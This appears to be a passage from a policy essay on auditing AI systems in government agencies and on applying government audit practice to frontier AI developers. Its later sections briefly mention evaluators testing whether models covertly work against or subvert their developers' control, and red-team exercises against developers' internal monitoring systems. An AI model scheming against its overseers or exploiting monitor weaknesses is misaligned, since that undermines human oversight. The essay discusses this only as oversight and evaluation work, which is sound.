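Vendor contracts are one obstacle. The Dutch agency responsible for passport photos had outsourced its photo software without clear terms, and the Algemene Rekenkamer found that the algorithm had become a black box even to the agency. An agency can't give auditors information that it has no right to see itself. Auditors can still test a system without seeing its code if they can submit inputs and observe the outputs. For the passport photo software, they could photograph volunteers with different skin tones under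 the same lighting and compare how often it rejects each group's photos.

If the vendor won't even allow queries, the auditor may be able to build a substitute. *How to evaluate automated decision systems* lists replicating a system's behavior with other systems and data as one method. The substitute can suggest where to look for bias, but its faults may not exist in the original.

Missing records are harder to work around because nobody can recreate them later. The Dutch agency that paid COVID-19 support to businesses used its experience to improve new versions of its algorithm, but it had no analysis of how awards differed from applications. It therefore remained unclear whether the agency had approved and refused the right applications.

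Checking an AI system for bias can require data on group membership, but European privacy law restricts organizations to the personal data they need. The Dutch auditors criticized the police for collecting nationality data that their crime predictions did not use, and for not checking the system for bias. Both criticisms are fair, but checking for bias by nationality would require that data. An organization could resolve this by establishing a lawful basis for the test, keeping the data separate from the prediction system, and giving only the testers access.

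Skills and cost also limit auditors. The National Audit Office says they need to understand how models learn, read common programming languages, use suitable software and know the basics of cloud computing. The organizations they audit may not be able to help, since those in the Dutch audit did not routinely have the expertise to look for bias. Shortages don't seem to be the whole explanation, because the department in New York didn't ask the city's existing technology office for help.

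Auditors also lack an agreed standard for judging the results. Compact's *AI Assurance strategies for black box models* proposes a structured approach based on risk, and disputes some people's view that meaningful audits are difficult until the EU finishes its standard for assessing systems under the AI Act. *Onderzoeksrapport Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026), a Dutch research report, finds that the role of quantitative measures is often unclear to both lawyers and data scientists, despite several official guides to preventing discrimination. With the two hiring tools, for example, an auditor can correctly calculate a ratio of 0.60 and still need a lawyer to say whether it breaks the law.

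These obstacles are easier to remove before an agency buys a system than after something goes wrong. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines auditability as a system's capacity to be independently assessed throughout its life. An agency can secure this in the contract by requiring logs, notice of changes and query access for auditors.

### Testing a general-purpose language model

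Most of these methods suit a fixed classifier, a model that sorts each case into one of a few categories and stays the same until somebody retrains it. If a classifier can only answer "pay" or "check", an auditor can count its mistakes. A language model might answer the same letter from a claimant in thousands of different ways, some acceptable and some not. If people grade the answers, they may disagree. If another language model grades them, the auditor has to test that model too.

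Vendors' secrecy about training data often prevents auditors from doing the data check. It also means auditors can't be sure the model hasn't already seen published test questions. New questions based on the agency's own work avoid most of this problem and are more relevant, because a chatbot can do well on general exams and still explain a country's housing benefit rules incorrectly.

An auditor learns less from rerunning a chatbot than from rerunning a classifier, because a chatbot's answers vary and the vendor may have replaced the version the agency used. The answers also depend on the agency's instructions to the model and the documents the model can search. The auditor therefore has to test the whole application and record the version of each part.

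The changed-input test adapts well to language models. Suppose a benefits office uses one to mark urgent letters. An auditor writes 500 letters and submits each one twice, once with a name typical of group A and once with a name typical of group B. The model treats both versions alike in 460 pairs, marks only the group A version as urgent in 30, and marks only the group B version as urgent in 10. If names made no difference, the 40 pairs with different results should split about evenly. A split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would occur by chance only about once in 450 tests, so the auditor has good evidence that names matter. The auditor needs no access beyond the ability to submit letters. But the result applies only to this task and these names, and the names may also suggest age or class, which could explain some of the difference.

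Auditors have begun to adapt their guides. *Development of effective methods and tools for the auditing of AI algorithms* (Brand, Hoffmann and Van der Merwe, 2025) proposes an audit framework for national audit offices. *AI Auditing*, by Brand, Hoffmann and colleagues, presents results from the same line of work. It covers risk categories, data governance and bias across a system's life, and treats generative AI as a source of new challenges. The five audit offices behind the original catalogue have also produced a catalogue with Brazil's audit office. The National Audit Office's *AI auditing tool* describes checklists that include evaluation before deployment, change control and monitoring of live operation.

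Change control is especially important for a model that a vendor can update at any time. An agency could keep 300 questions with agreed answers and run them on each new version before accepting it. It should compare individual answers as well as totals. If the old and new versions each get 15 wrong, the error rate stays at 5%, but the new version could be wrong on 15 different questions, including one on which staff had learned to trust the model.

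Prepared questions can't cover everything people will ask, so the auditor should also draw a random sample of real conversations and have specialists grade them. As with a sample of inventory uses, even if they find no serious errors in 300 conversations, the true rate could be almost 1%. For a chatbot that answers 100,000 questions a year, that would mean nearly 1,000 serious errors annually.

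## Which risks an audit can see

To find a chatbot's errors, an auditor has to know that the chatbot exists, get access to it and finish while the results still apply. Auditors often lack at least one of these. A visible risk is one that an audit can establish in time to be useful, which takes five conditions:

1. The auditor knows about the system.
2. A criterion covers the risk, so the auditor can say what the agency should have done.
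3. The agency or its vendor has kept evidence that bears on the risk.
4. The auditor has the access and the skill to read that evidence.
5. The audit ends in time for someone to act on it.

An audit can miss serious risks while catching minor ones. An auditor can easily establish that a form is missing, even if the system it covers is harmless, but a dangerous fault may leave no record.

### Is each condition necessary?

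An auditor can find a risk without knowing about the system at the start. Complaints about wrongly stopped benefits could lead the auditor to a model that isn't on any list. An anonymous survey could show that a third of an office uses unapproved chatbots, but not which ones. That would establish a general risk, though the auditor couldn't tell which data had leaked or which decisions the chatbots had influenced.

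Auditors can more easily work around the need for a criterion, because they can borrow standards from outside experts. HSToday's *GAO* summarizes a privacy review in which GAO assembled a panel of experts, compiled a list of AI privacy risks and checked whether OMB's guidance covered them. GAO found gaps and made two recommendations to OMB, which did not comment. An auditor can therefore report that a rule is missing, but GAO could hardly have faulted an individual agency for breaking a rule that OMB had not written.

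An auditor who can run the model can test its present behavior without saved records. But those tests can't show how the model made a decision last year if the vendor has since replaced that version. The auditor can report that records are missing, but this doesn't show whether anyone was harmed.

An audit office can hire people with skills it lacks, but hiring doesn't give it access to the AI system. It can sometimes still measure errors from stored outputs without the vendor's help. A late audit can't prevent the harm it describes, but it can still be used to support compensation or warn another agency against buying the same tool.

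An audit normally needs all five conditions to see a risk, so moderate weaknesses compound. If each condition held for 80% of risks, independently of the others, all five would hold for only about a third (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The real share would probably be higher, because an agency that lists its systems carefully is also more likely to keep test records.

### Seven risks compared

The table applies the conditions to seven risks at a typical US agency:

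| Risk | System known | Criterion | Evidence kept | Access and skill | In time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing security approval | Met if listed | Met | Met | Met | Usually met |
| Biased decisions | Met if listed | Partly: fairness measures conflict | Often fails: no group data or test records | Partly | Partly |
| Errors in clinical notes | Met for approved tools | Partly: strict rules need a high-impact label | Fails if nobody marks AI-written notes | Partly | Partly |
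| Shadow AI | Fails | Met: approval rules | Partly: network logs | Partly | Unknown |
| Vendor silently changes a model | Partly: product known, version not | Partly: depends on the contract | Fails unless the agency repeats its tests | Often fails | Often fails |
| Many agencies rely on one supplier | Partly: no shared list by model | Fails for the combined risk | Partly: scattered across agencies | Partly: an inspector general covers one agency | Possible |
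| Staff lose the ability to check | Met if listed | Mostly fails: rules cover training only | Fails without an earlier measurement | Partly | Often fails: the loss is gradual |

Missing approvals, like the 73 at the Agriculture Department, are the easiest to see because an auditor only has to look for a document. Bias is harder to see, even when the law is clear, because an auditor has to start a new test if test records are missing, as Bracken describes at the IRS. IRS officials also told GAO that staff cuts would mean fewer tax audits and so less data for retraining models. Having less data would also make it harder to check whether a model selects the right taxpayers.

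Like the five offices that shared one model, agencies that share a supplier can each pass their own audit and still fail at the same time. In August 2025, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the whole government, reported agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that let any agency use their models. GAO can look across agencies, but it would need a criterion for how much dependence is too much. OMB asks for contract terms that guard against vendor lock-in. These terms help an agency leave its supplier but don't limit how many agencies depend on that supplier. OMB has also directed agencies to consolidate their purchasing through GSA, which could increase their dependence on the same suppliers.

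Staff can lose the ability to check AI when it replaces their skills. The IRS listed tools that read its old computer code and draft modern replacements, including one for a tax system that uses a 60-year-old language. The IRS said these tools would reduce its need for staff skilled in old languages. But those staff are best able to tell whether the new code is right.

An auditor could test whether staff have become worse at catching errors since an AI tool arrived by giving them 50 AI outputs with planted errors. If they catch only 30, the auditor needs to know how many they would have caught before the tool arrived. An agency that didn't measure this beforehand can't supply the number later.

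### Chat tools in veterans' health care

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) gives its clinical staff two general-purpose chatbots that they may use with patient information: VA GPT, which the department created, and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. Staff enter clinical details and a prompt, and the chatbot drafts a note or summarizes the patient's care. The VA Office of Inspector General (OIG) examined this practice in *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026).

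The review began on October 14, 2025, and the inspectors finished analyzing their evidence on February 5, 2026, after losing more than three weeks to a government shutdown. They read policies, internal messages and meeting minutes, and interviewed leaders in the health administration and the IT office. They did not report testing the chatbots or comparing AI-drafted notes with what happened during appointments.

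The department could not measure how widely staff used the chatbots for clinical work. Its two online discussion sites about AI had 10,997 and 4,835 active users over 90 days, but staff could visit them without using a chatbot for clinical work. The inspectors found better evidence in an app that two employees had built for sharing prompts. Of its 135 prompts, 79 were clinical: 56 for writing notes, 17 for summaries and six for other purposes. Staff chose which prompts to share, so the counts show what some of them wanted the chatbots to do but not how common clinical use was.

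VA was also piloting Ambient AI Scribe, which listens to appointments and drafts notes. The department had labeled the scribe high-impact, so VA had to test and monitor it. It had not given the chatbots that label, although most of the shared clinical prompts asked them to do a similar job. VA leaders compared the chatbots to search engines and stressed individual users' responsibility. The inspectors called the comparison flawed because a search engine finds links to websites, while a chatbot combines and transforms its sources into new text.

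The inspectors' objection is persuasive because an error in a drafted note may look like any other sentence about the patient, while a doctor who follows a search link can read the source. No field in OMB's inventory would have revealed this problem, since the same chatbot can draft an email or a medical record, depending on the prompt. GAO (2025) told a House subcommittee in September 2025 that VA had still not carried out GAO's recommendation to update VA's AI inventory, but even a current entry for Copilot Chat would not have shown what clinicians were asking it to write.

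To show how serious errors could be, the inspectors cited a 2025 study by Elham Asgari and colleagues on AI-written clinical documentation. It found a fabrication rate of 1.5%, and 44% of the fabrications were major, meaning they could have affected diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. If the resulting rate of about 0.66% is per sentence and errors occur independently, about 18% of 30-sentence notes would contain at least one major fabrication before correction. The AI also omitted 3.5% of the sentences with relevant clinical information. These figures don't come from VA's chatbots, so they support the concern but don't show how often VA's notes were wrong.

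The inspectors could not answer that question from VA's own records. VA's patient safety reporting system, which it shares with the military health system, receives about 180,000 reports a year. The inspectors searched it for any mention of AI and found none. The system had no category for AI, and a safety manager might classify an incident by what happened to the patient without recording that a chatbot had written the note. VA also had no way to identify AI-written notes afterward.

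Finding no mention of AI in incident reports is therefore weak evidence of safety. If AI had contributed to 20 reported incidents and each report had a 5% chance of saying so, there would still be about a 36% chance that none of them mentioned it.

Poor coordination made the gap harder to close. The leaders who provided the chatbots had not involved the National Center for Patient Safety. The center's AI lead reported only one meeting about AI with the health administration's digital office. The center had asked in 2025 for an AI category in the reporting system but had not received a decision.

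Three months into its review and before its final report, VA OIG issued a memorandum, *Review of VHA’s Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (January 15, 2026), warning of a potential patient safety risk. The memorandum made no recommendations and, as Task & Purpose noted, described no specific cases in which the chatbots had put patients at risk. VA still responded by adding a patient safety representative to its AI subcommittee and planning an AI category for safety reports.

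The full report, released on June 11, recommended that VA define which clinical uses it permits and who oversees them, evaluate whether the chatbots need the scribe's safeguards, and add AI risks to its patient safety programs. The department agreed with the first recommendation in principle and with the other two outright. It promised guidance on testing, monitoring, training and penalties for misuse, and set a target date of April 2027 for all three recommendations. Its reply on safeguards goes further than the recommendation, which VA could have satisfied by evaluating the question and deciding to do nothing. But the target date is 15 months after the first warning, and clinicians could keep using the chatbots in the meantime.

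One VA leader explained the light approach by telling the inspectors that the guidance was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level", and M-25-21 directs agencies to remove unnecessary bureaucracy. Approving every prompt centrally would also make a general chatbot much less useful. But the memorandum also requires safeguards in proportion to the expected risk, and VA could not tell which safeguards were proportionate without knowing how often the chatbots made clinical errors.

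The inspectors found that safeguards and records were missing, but they did not determine how many notes contained errors or whether any patient was harmed. They learned this much partly because two employees happened to have built an app that saved the prompts.

### What agencies know about the AI they buy

Auditors can question the agency that bought an AI system, but the vendor often knows more about it. For its April 2026 review of 13 AI acquisitions, GAO analyzed 44 contracts and other agreements and interviewed officials at GSA, VA and the departments of Defense and Homeland Security. GAO identified most of the civilian cases through public inventories and news reports, but agency leaders suggested one that was not in the public inventory.

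Agencies sometimes acquire AI without planning to. GSA bought software for tracking building and equipment maintenance, and the vendor offered a customer service chatbot that GSA had not asked for. GAO warned that contracts without AI terms increase the risk of problems such as model drift, in which a model becomes less reliable over time, though it did not report drift in this chatbot.

In other cases, the agency knew what it was buying but could not make the vendor test it. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used generative AI to help communities write plans for natural disasters. To meet its deadlines, FEMA bought the tool through an existing contract whose terms did not let it require testing after the award. The Defense Department's Maven program, which analyzes imagery to find potential targets, began without well-defined requirements, and officials learned that they could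 not hold vendors accountable for weekly deliverables.

FEMA staff found that a model for assessing storm and other disaster damage from aerial images struggled to tell different types of dwellings apart. They also expected it to be less accurate in regions unlike those in its training images. They told the vendor but did not document this feedback, so FEMA staff in another region might have used the model without knowing its weaknesses. An auditor who read only the files would also have missed them.

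Officials at all five agencies GAO interviewed, including the Commerce Department, said they had too little access to technical experts and found AI hard to test. But GAO picked out the problems that most of them had raised and then checked these with all five, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if all five had raised the problems unprompted. The 13 cases GAO reviewed also can't represent all federal purchases.

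Some agencies did better. GSA's USAi platform gives agencies access to several companies' models, and GSA repeatedly runs the same performance tests on leading models. Repeating the tests could reveal changes a vendor had not announced, at least on tasks the tests cover. Maven gave small contracts to several vendors to try their systems before making larger commitments.

In all four of its recommendations, GAO asked agencies to collect and share lessons from their purchases, and all four agencies agreed. GAO's criterion came from OMB, which had told agencies to share what they learned. A shared record would have helped with FEMA's dwelling problem, but it can't give an agency the right to test a product if the contract doesn't include that right.

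### How quickly findings age

GAO began its IRS audit in April 2024 and published it 23 months later. The inventory it analyzed in most detail dated from June 2025 and was nine months old at publication. By then, the IRS had rewritten its AI policy and retired two of its six tools for extracting data from paper tax forms. It had also retired both of the tools for modernizing old code that GAO had identified as similar. The June 2025 inventory listed 126 active AI uses. In September 2026, *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026) reported that the agency had hundreds, some of which it had not yet assessed for risk.

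Even modest turnover makes a list of AI tools unreliable over a long audit. If 2% of an agency's tools were shut down or changed substantially each month, about 17% of the list would be out of date after nine months and 37% after 23 months.

The same thing happened in GAO's review of AI purchases, which took 18 months. Three of the 13 systems were no longer in use when the report was published, although VA had retired one of them, a tool for detecting signs of suicidal thinking in survey responses, before the review began. The report states that FEMA had recently chosen to keep its damage-assessment vendor for another 12 months, but its appendix notes that officials reported the effort retired in February 2026.

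Findings about an agency's processes usually last longer than findings about particular tools. If nobody has searched the IRS's old contracts for AI, that gap remains even after the agency retires a chatbot. The publication date can also exaggerate the delay, because officials learn about problems during the audit. For example, the IRS corrected the wrong deployment dates in its inventory long before GAO published its report.

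Shortening an audit can make it less thorough. GAO, for example, needed time to compare entries with technical documents and question the people responsible. The VA inspectors avoided much of this conflict between speed and thoroughness by sending a short warning first and a full report later. This works best when the early evidence is strong enough to justify caution, because a mistaken warning could make staff abandon a useful tool.

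### The skills auditors need

The four people named as the VA review's inspection team had qualifications in psychology, social work, law and medicine. These suited their work of recognizing clinical prompts and judging what an error could mean for a patient. To measure how often the chatbots made such errors, they would also have needed someone to design a test and clinicians to grade hundreds of notes.

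GAO has more technical resources than most audit offices. In its August 2026 strategy for its own use of AI, GAO (2026) describes an Innovation Lab where staff can try new AI tools, and a network of outside experts in government, universities and industry. These resources could help auditors test AI systems, but the lab does not give them access to the systems of the agencies they audit.

Auditors also use AI to read evidence. Graham (2026) reports in *VA watchdog uses AI to help compile healthcare facility audits* that the VA inspector general's staff use Copilot Chat to review material such as interview transcripts and questionnaire responses. They also did this when reviewing VA's chatbots, using prompts reviewed by their peers. According to VA OIG, they confirmed that the output was faithful to the source material and did not use AI as a principal basis for decisions.

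Checking the output against its sources works well for catching fabrications but less well for catching omissions, because a summary can leave out an important answer even if every sentence in it is true. Unless the inspectors also read the transcripts in full, they could have missed evidence without knowing it. An audit office could measure omissions by having one person read a random sample of transcripts without the tool and comparing the findings with those made using it.

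### Describing risks that have no criterion

GAO can describe a risk to Congress without auditing anyone. For *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a technology assessment of AI and cyberattacks published in November, GAO reviewed literature and agency documents, interviewed officials, academics and companies, and held a multi-day meeting of experts. One example in the assessment, from industry reporting, is an attacker with little skill who used several commercial AI services in February 2026 to break into devices with weak passwords. In another, from June, attackers set up a group of AI agents to find attack techniques and test malicious code against security products.

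An ordinary audit would have trouble assessing generative AI's role in cybersecurity because, GAO reports, there are no widely accepted criteria for evaluating what the technology can do in cyberattack or defense. An auditor could fault an agency for weak passwords, but not for weak protection against AI agents, because there is no agreed standard for that protection. Misbehavior by frontier models is hard to audit for the same reason.

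The assessment offers 16 policy options. They include expanding places to test AI, requiring a person to authorize important actions by security tools, and keeping a simpler backup in case an AI system fails. Another is to keep staff skilled in current security practices, which addresses a risk that agencies seldom have to measure. A shorter GAO publication on generative AI instead lists questions for policymakers, such as what actions could reduce the risks of malicious use.

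GAO can use these publications to warn Congress about a risk before it has caused enough damage to leave good records. They can't establish whether, or how much, a particular agency is exposed, because GAO doesn't test agencies' systems when preparing them. Two reported attacks also don't show how common such attacks are. GAO addresses the options to legislatures, agencies, standards bodies and industry together, so no single official has to accept or reject them, and GAO has no recommendation to follow up.

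An option can become auditable if someone with authority makes it a requirement. If OMB required human authorization for important actions by AI security tools, agencies would have to decide which actions count and log each approval. An auditor could then compare the tool's actions with the logged approvals. Until then, GAO can explain why unsupervised action is dangerous, but an agency that allows it is not violating such a requirement.

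## What frontier AI oversight could borrow from government audit

Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, face few rules in the United States that an auditor could check them against. Most outside scrutiny of them depends on contracts they chose to sign. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes something closer to a profession, in which independent experts with access to non-public information verify developers' claims about safety and security. Some of the paper's authors work for organizations that assess AI companies and could gain business from the idea, which is a reason to read the proposal critically, but the comparison with older kinds of audit is still useful.

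### Outside scrutiny in December 2026

In September 2026, six companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord had no deadlines until the companies agreed to some in December, as *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports. By December 31, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic are each to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they aim to have an independent board committee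 meet to review compliance. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish any work, so a company could meet the December audit requirement just by hiring one.

Anthropic and OpenAI had already let outsiders in. On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* introduced four organizations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, compares their assignments, and two of the assessors published details of their own, in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*:

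| Assessor at OpenAI | What it assesses | Notable condition |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would detect it | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by rewarding success) | Sets its own priorities, but only within that run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's internal tests for deception and similar behavior | Six weeks; no publishing of results on models used only inside OpenAI |
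| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Writes mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September. Transluce says the access it has is not comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics said that the assessors' scope was very narrow and that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

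The law requires less than these contracts in some places and more in others. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself or through independent experts. Its enforcement powers over those developers began in August 2026. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report critical incidents and send summaries of the risks from their internal use of models to the state. They must disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but they don't have to use any. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

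Congress has passed no comparable law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. They are Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act; Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require approval before a company releases an advanced model; and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft that would put government evaluators inside the companies. The SAFE AI Act would change outside access the most, because evaluators would no longer need a company's invitation.

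### Access by law

Evaluators currently see what the developer agrees to show them. Transluce can ask OpenAI for more access as its work proceeds, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, training metrics and interviews with researchers between August 12 and October 29. This was more than METR had expected, but Anthropic could refuse individual requests.

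GAO has a statutory right to agencies' records. If an agency withholds one, GAO can make a formal written request, report the refusal to Congress and eventually sue. But GAO can't sue for records of activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence, and the president or OMB's director can block a suit over certain other records by certifying that disclosure would substantially impair the government's operations. OMB's director also writes the AI rules that GAO audits. A suit can also fail, as in 2002, when a federal judge ruled that GAO's head had no standing to sue for records of Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force and dismissed the case. GAO did not appeal. Congress reaffirmed GAO's right to records in a 2017 law.

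GAO has no general right to inspect a private AI company, although it can examine some records of government contractors. Congress would have to create that right for whoever audits the developers. It could copy GAO's procedure, which includes a written request, a deadline, a signed refusal that gives reasons, and a court to settle the dispute. Contracts could provide all of these except the court. Transluce already plans to publish which requests OpenAI approved or declined and how those decisions affected its conclusions, and it can take a dispute to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Alternatively, Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments make audits a condition of buying the models.

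Developers can reasonably object that every outsider who holds their secrets is another target for thieves. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its infrastructure, although it believes they reached no sensitive information. But auditors can be allowed to inspect material without being allowed to copy it. Brundage and colleagues propose that a few members of an audit team read the most sensitive material on site, under a restrictive confidentiality agreement.

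A harder worry to answer is that a company forced to disclose information will hand over only the legal minimum, while a willing one might explain what its numbers mean. METR's interviews with researchers were probably more useful than files would have been. But a legal minimum wouldn't stop a company from offering more, and voluntary access is least dependable when the company expects bad news.

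### Independence from the audited body

Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI pays for the computing and must approve the staff who take part. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it doesn't depend on developers' fees. But it acknowledges that the companies have given it access and free use of their models. Goodfire's position is less clear. Mowshowitz thinks its assignment looks much like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company.

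Developers' control over publication has loosened. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's legal and communications team had to approve the post. Under the November terms, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavorable.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and SE Gyges argues that the independence rules for accountants would probably force METR to recuse itself. The essay also objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

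Part of this criticism would also apply to GAO, which can't give orders to the agencies it audits. But those agencies can't dismiss GAO. GAO's head, the comptroller general, serves a single 15-year term, and only Congress can remove them, by impeachment or by a joint resolution for specific causes. Congress also sets GAO's budget.

Inspectors general are less secure. On January 24, 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17 of them without giving Congress the 30 days' notice and detailed reasons that the law requires. A federal judge ruled the dismissals unlawful in September but did not reinstate them. They included the inspectors general of the Agriculture Department, the VA and the SBA. All three offices criticized their agencies' management of AI in 2026, which is some evidence that an office can keep criticizing its agency after its leader is removed. But outsiders can't tell which reviews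 the offices decided not to start.

GAO has also been under pressure. In 2025, the House Appropriations Committee proposed cutting its budget by almost half while GAO was examining whether the administration had unlawfully withheld money Congress had approved. The final law kept the budget at about $812 million. Comptroller General Gene Dodaro's term ended in December 2025, and Orice Williams Brown took over as acting head, without the protection of a 15-year term.

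Frontier AI oversight could borrow the independence of government auditors without relying on public auditors. An auditor is protected when the body it audits can't choose, pay or dismiss it, but under the accord each company hires its own. A regulator could instead assign auditors from an accredited pool for fixed terms, pay them from a levy on all developers and publish the reason for any early removal. Brundage and colleagues also recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties and that people wait before moving between a developer and its auditor, in either direction.

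Strict independence rules could exclude most of the people who know how to test a frontier model, since they have often worked with one another. While evaluators are scarce, that is a good reason not to copy the accountants' rules in full, but it doesn't justify letting the company choose its evaluator. An evaluator with a former colleague on the safety team can step aside from that part of the work, but recusal doesn't help if the company can end the whole arrangement after a bad report.

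### Published criteria

An auditor can compare a federal agency's conduct with a dated memorandum written outside the agency. AI developers usually supply the criteria for their own audits. In September, OpenAI published four areas it wanted assessors to examine and seven principles for how they should work, including time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Apollo is testing four claims, including that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' control. The minimum standards due in January will be the companies' own internal standards.

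Such criteria are still useful, because a company that breaks its own published promise can't excuse itself by calling the rule unreasonable. But a company can also avoid failing by promising less. Suppose one developer promises to test models before any employee uses them, and another promises to test only before public release. If both give staff an untested model, only the first has broken a promise, although the danger may be the same. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose that auditors judge companies against regulations and industry best practice as well as the companies' own policies, and that auditors choose their own measures.

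Borrowing from M-25-21 would mean writing duties that an outsider can check, such as "no model gets access to company code until a named official has signed the results of its safety tests." An auditor could check this duty by comparing the date of the signature with the date the model received access, but couldn't check a promise to "deploy responsibly" that way.

Oversight rules could require tests that the auditor chooses and keeps secret. This would address the main argument against fixed criteria, which is that the science changes too quickly. A test chosen in January may be obsolete by June, and developers can train for a published test. Those are reasons not to publish the questions, but the requirement to test would still apply when the questions change. The Yellow Book similarly sets standards for the quality of auditors' evidence without specifying which faults they will find.

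### A standard of evidence

The best example of audit-like judgment at a frontier developer is METR's May 2026 review of a report by Anthropic. The company had argued that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research and development. METR (2026) found the report's evidence inadequate and agreed with the conclusion only because other evidence, including METR's own tests, had appeared since. The report relied partly on a small staff survey, and its summary counted a missing answer as a "no". Anthropic planned to revise the report in response.

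A missing answer can matter in a small survey. If 20 people were asked whether a model could do their job and all said no, the true share who would say yes could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence and assuming a random sample. If instead 19 said no and the one who left the question blank would have said yes, the limit would rise to about 22%. Neither result is strong evidence that a risk is very low.

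METR's November assessment is harder for outsiders to judge. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was frank about the uncertainty. According to Brinsa, the main analysis gave 1.9 times, other reasonable assumptions gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR's staff would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. But Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the redactions removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it redacted the details because they could help other developers speed up.

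Heavy redaction can be avoided. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. Earlier that year, METR (2026) read the unredacted version of an Anthropic report on sabotage and assessed the company's redactions against four criteria.

The Yellow Book requires auditors to document their work well enough for an experienced auditor with no connection to it to understand how they reached their conclusions, and it requires their offices to undergo outside peer review. The equivalent here would be for an evaluator from another organization to read METR's unredacted evidence and publish an opinion on whether it supports the estimate. Readers would still have to trust the evaluators, but they would no longer depend on a single team. Brundage and colleagues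 go further and propose an "auditor of auditors" modeled on the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of US public companies.

They also propose four assurance levels, so that readers know how much an audit can support:

| Level | What it means | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The peak of current practice; auditors rely heavily on what the company provides | Yes; recommended as a baseline |
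| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on company statements, a view of the whole company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Auditors take fewer assumptions for granted | No |
| AAL-4 | Auditors can rule out significant deception by the company | No |

The evidence an auditor needs depends on the claim, so requiring sufficient evidence need not silence early warnings. METR could not have proved a figure of exactly two, but "about twice, possibly 1.3 or 3 times" needs less support than "1.9 times". An auditor can publish a cautious claim early and a precise one later, much as the VA inspectors issued a short warning about chatbots before their full report. However, no standard of evidence can help much if the developer selects everything the auditor sees, so the gap between the first two levels and the last one is more important than the labels suggest.

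### Public follow-up of recommendations

GAO publishes each recommendation with the agency's response and lists it as open until GAO is satisfied. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to publish a similar list for its evaluators. METR reviewed the same section of Anthropic's risk reports in May and November 2026, so a determined reader can compare the two reviews and see which criticisms recur. METR staff also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring systems in March, and a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI in October. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities, and a reader would want to know how many the companies have fixed.

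A developer could number the recommendations, state within 60 days whether it agrees with each, set a date for acting on it, and let the evaluator decide when to close it. If a recommendation concerns a weakness in monitoring, the evaluator should repeat the attack and close the recommendation only if the monitor catches it. A new written procedure would be weaker evidence, as GAO's closures at Homeland Security show.

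Publishing a list of unrepaired weaknesses could help an attacker, or even a model that reads the public internet. The company could withhold the details and still publish the number of open findings, how serious they are and how long they have been open. A legislator or an insurer can learn a good deal from an entry such as "two severe findings open for more than 90 days", which reveals very little that an attacker could use.

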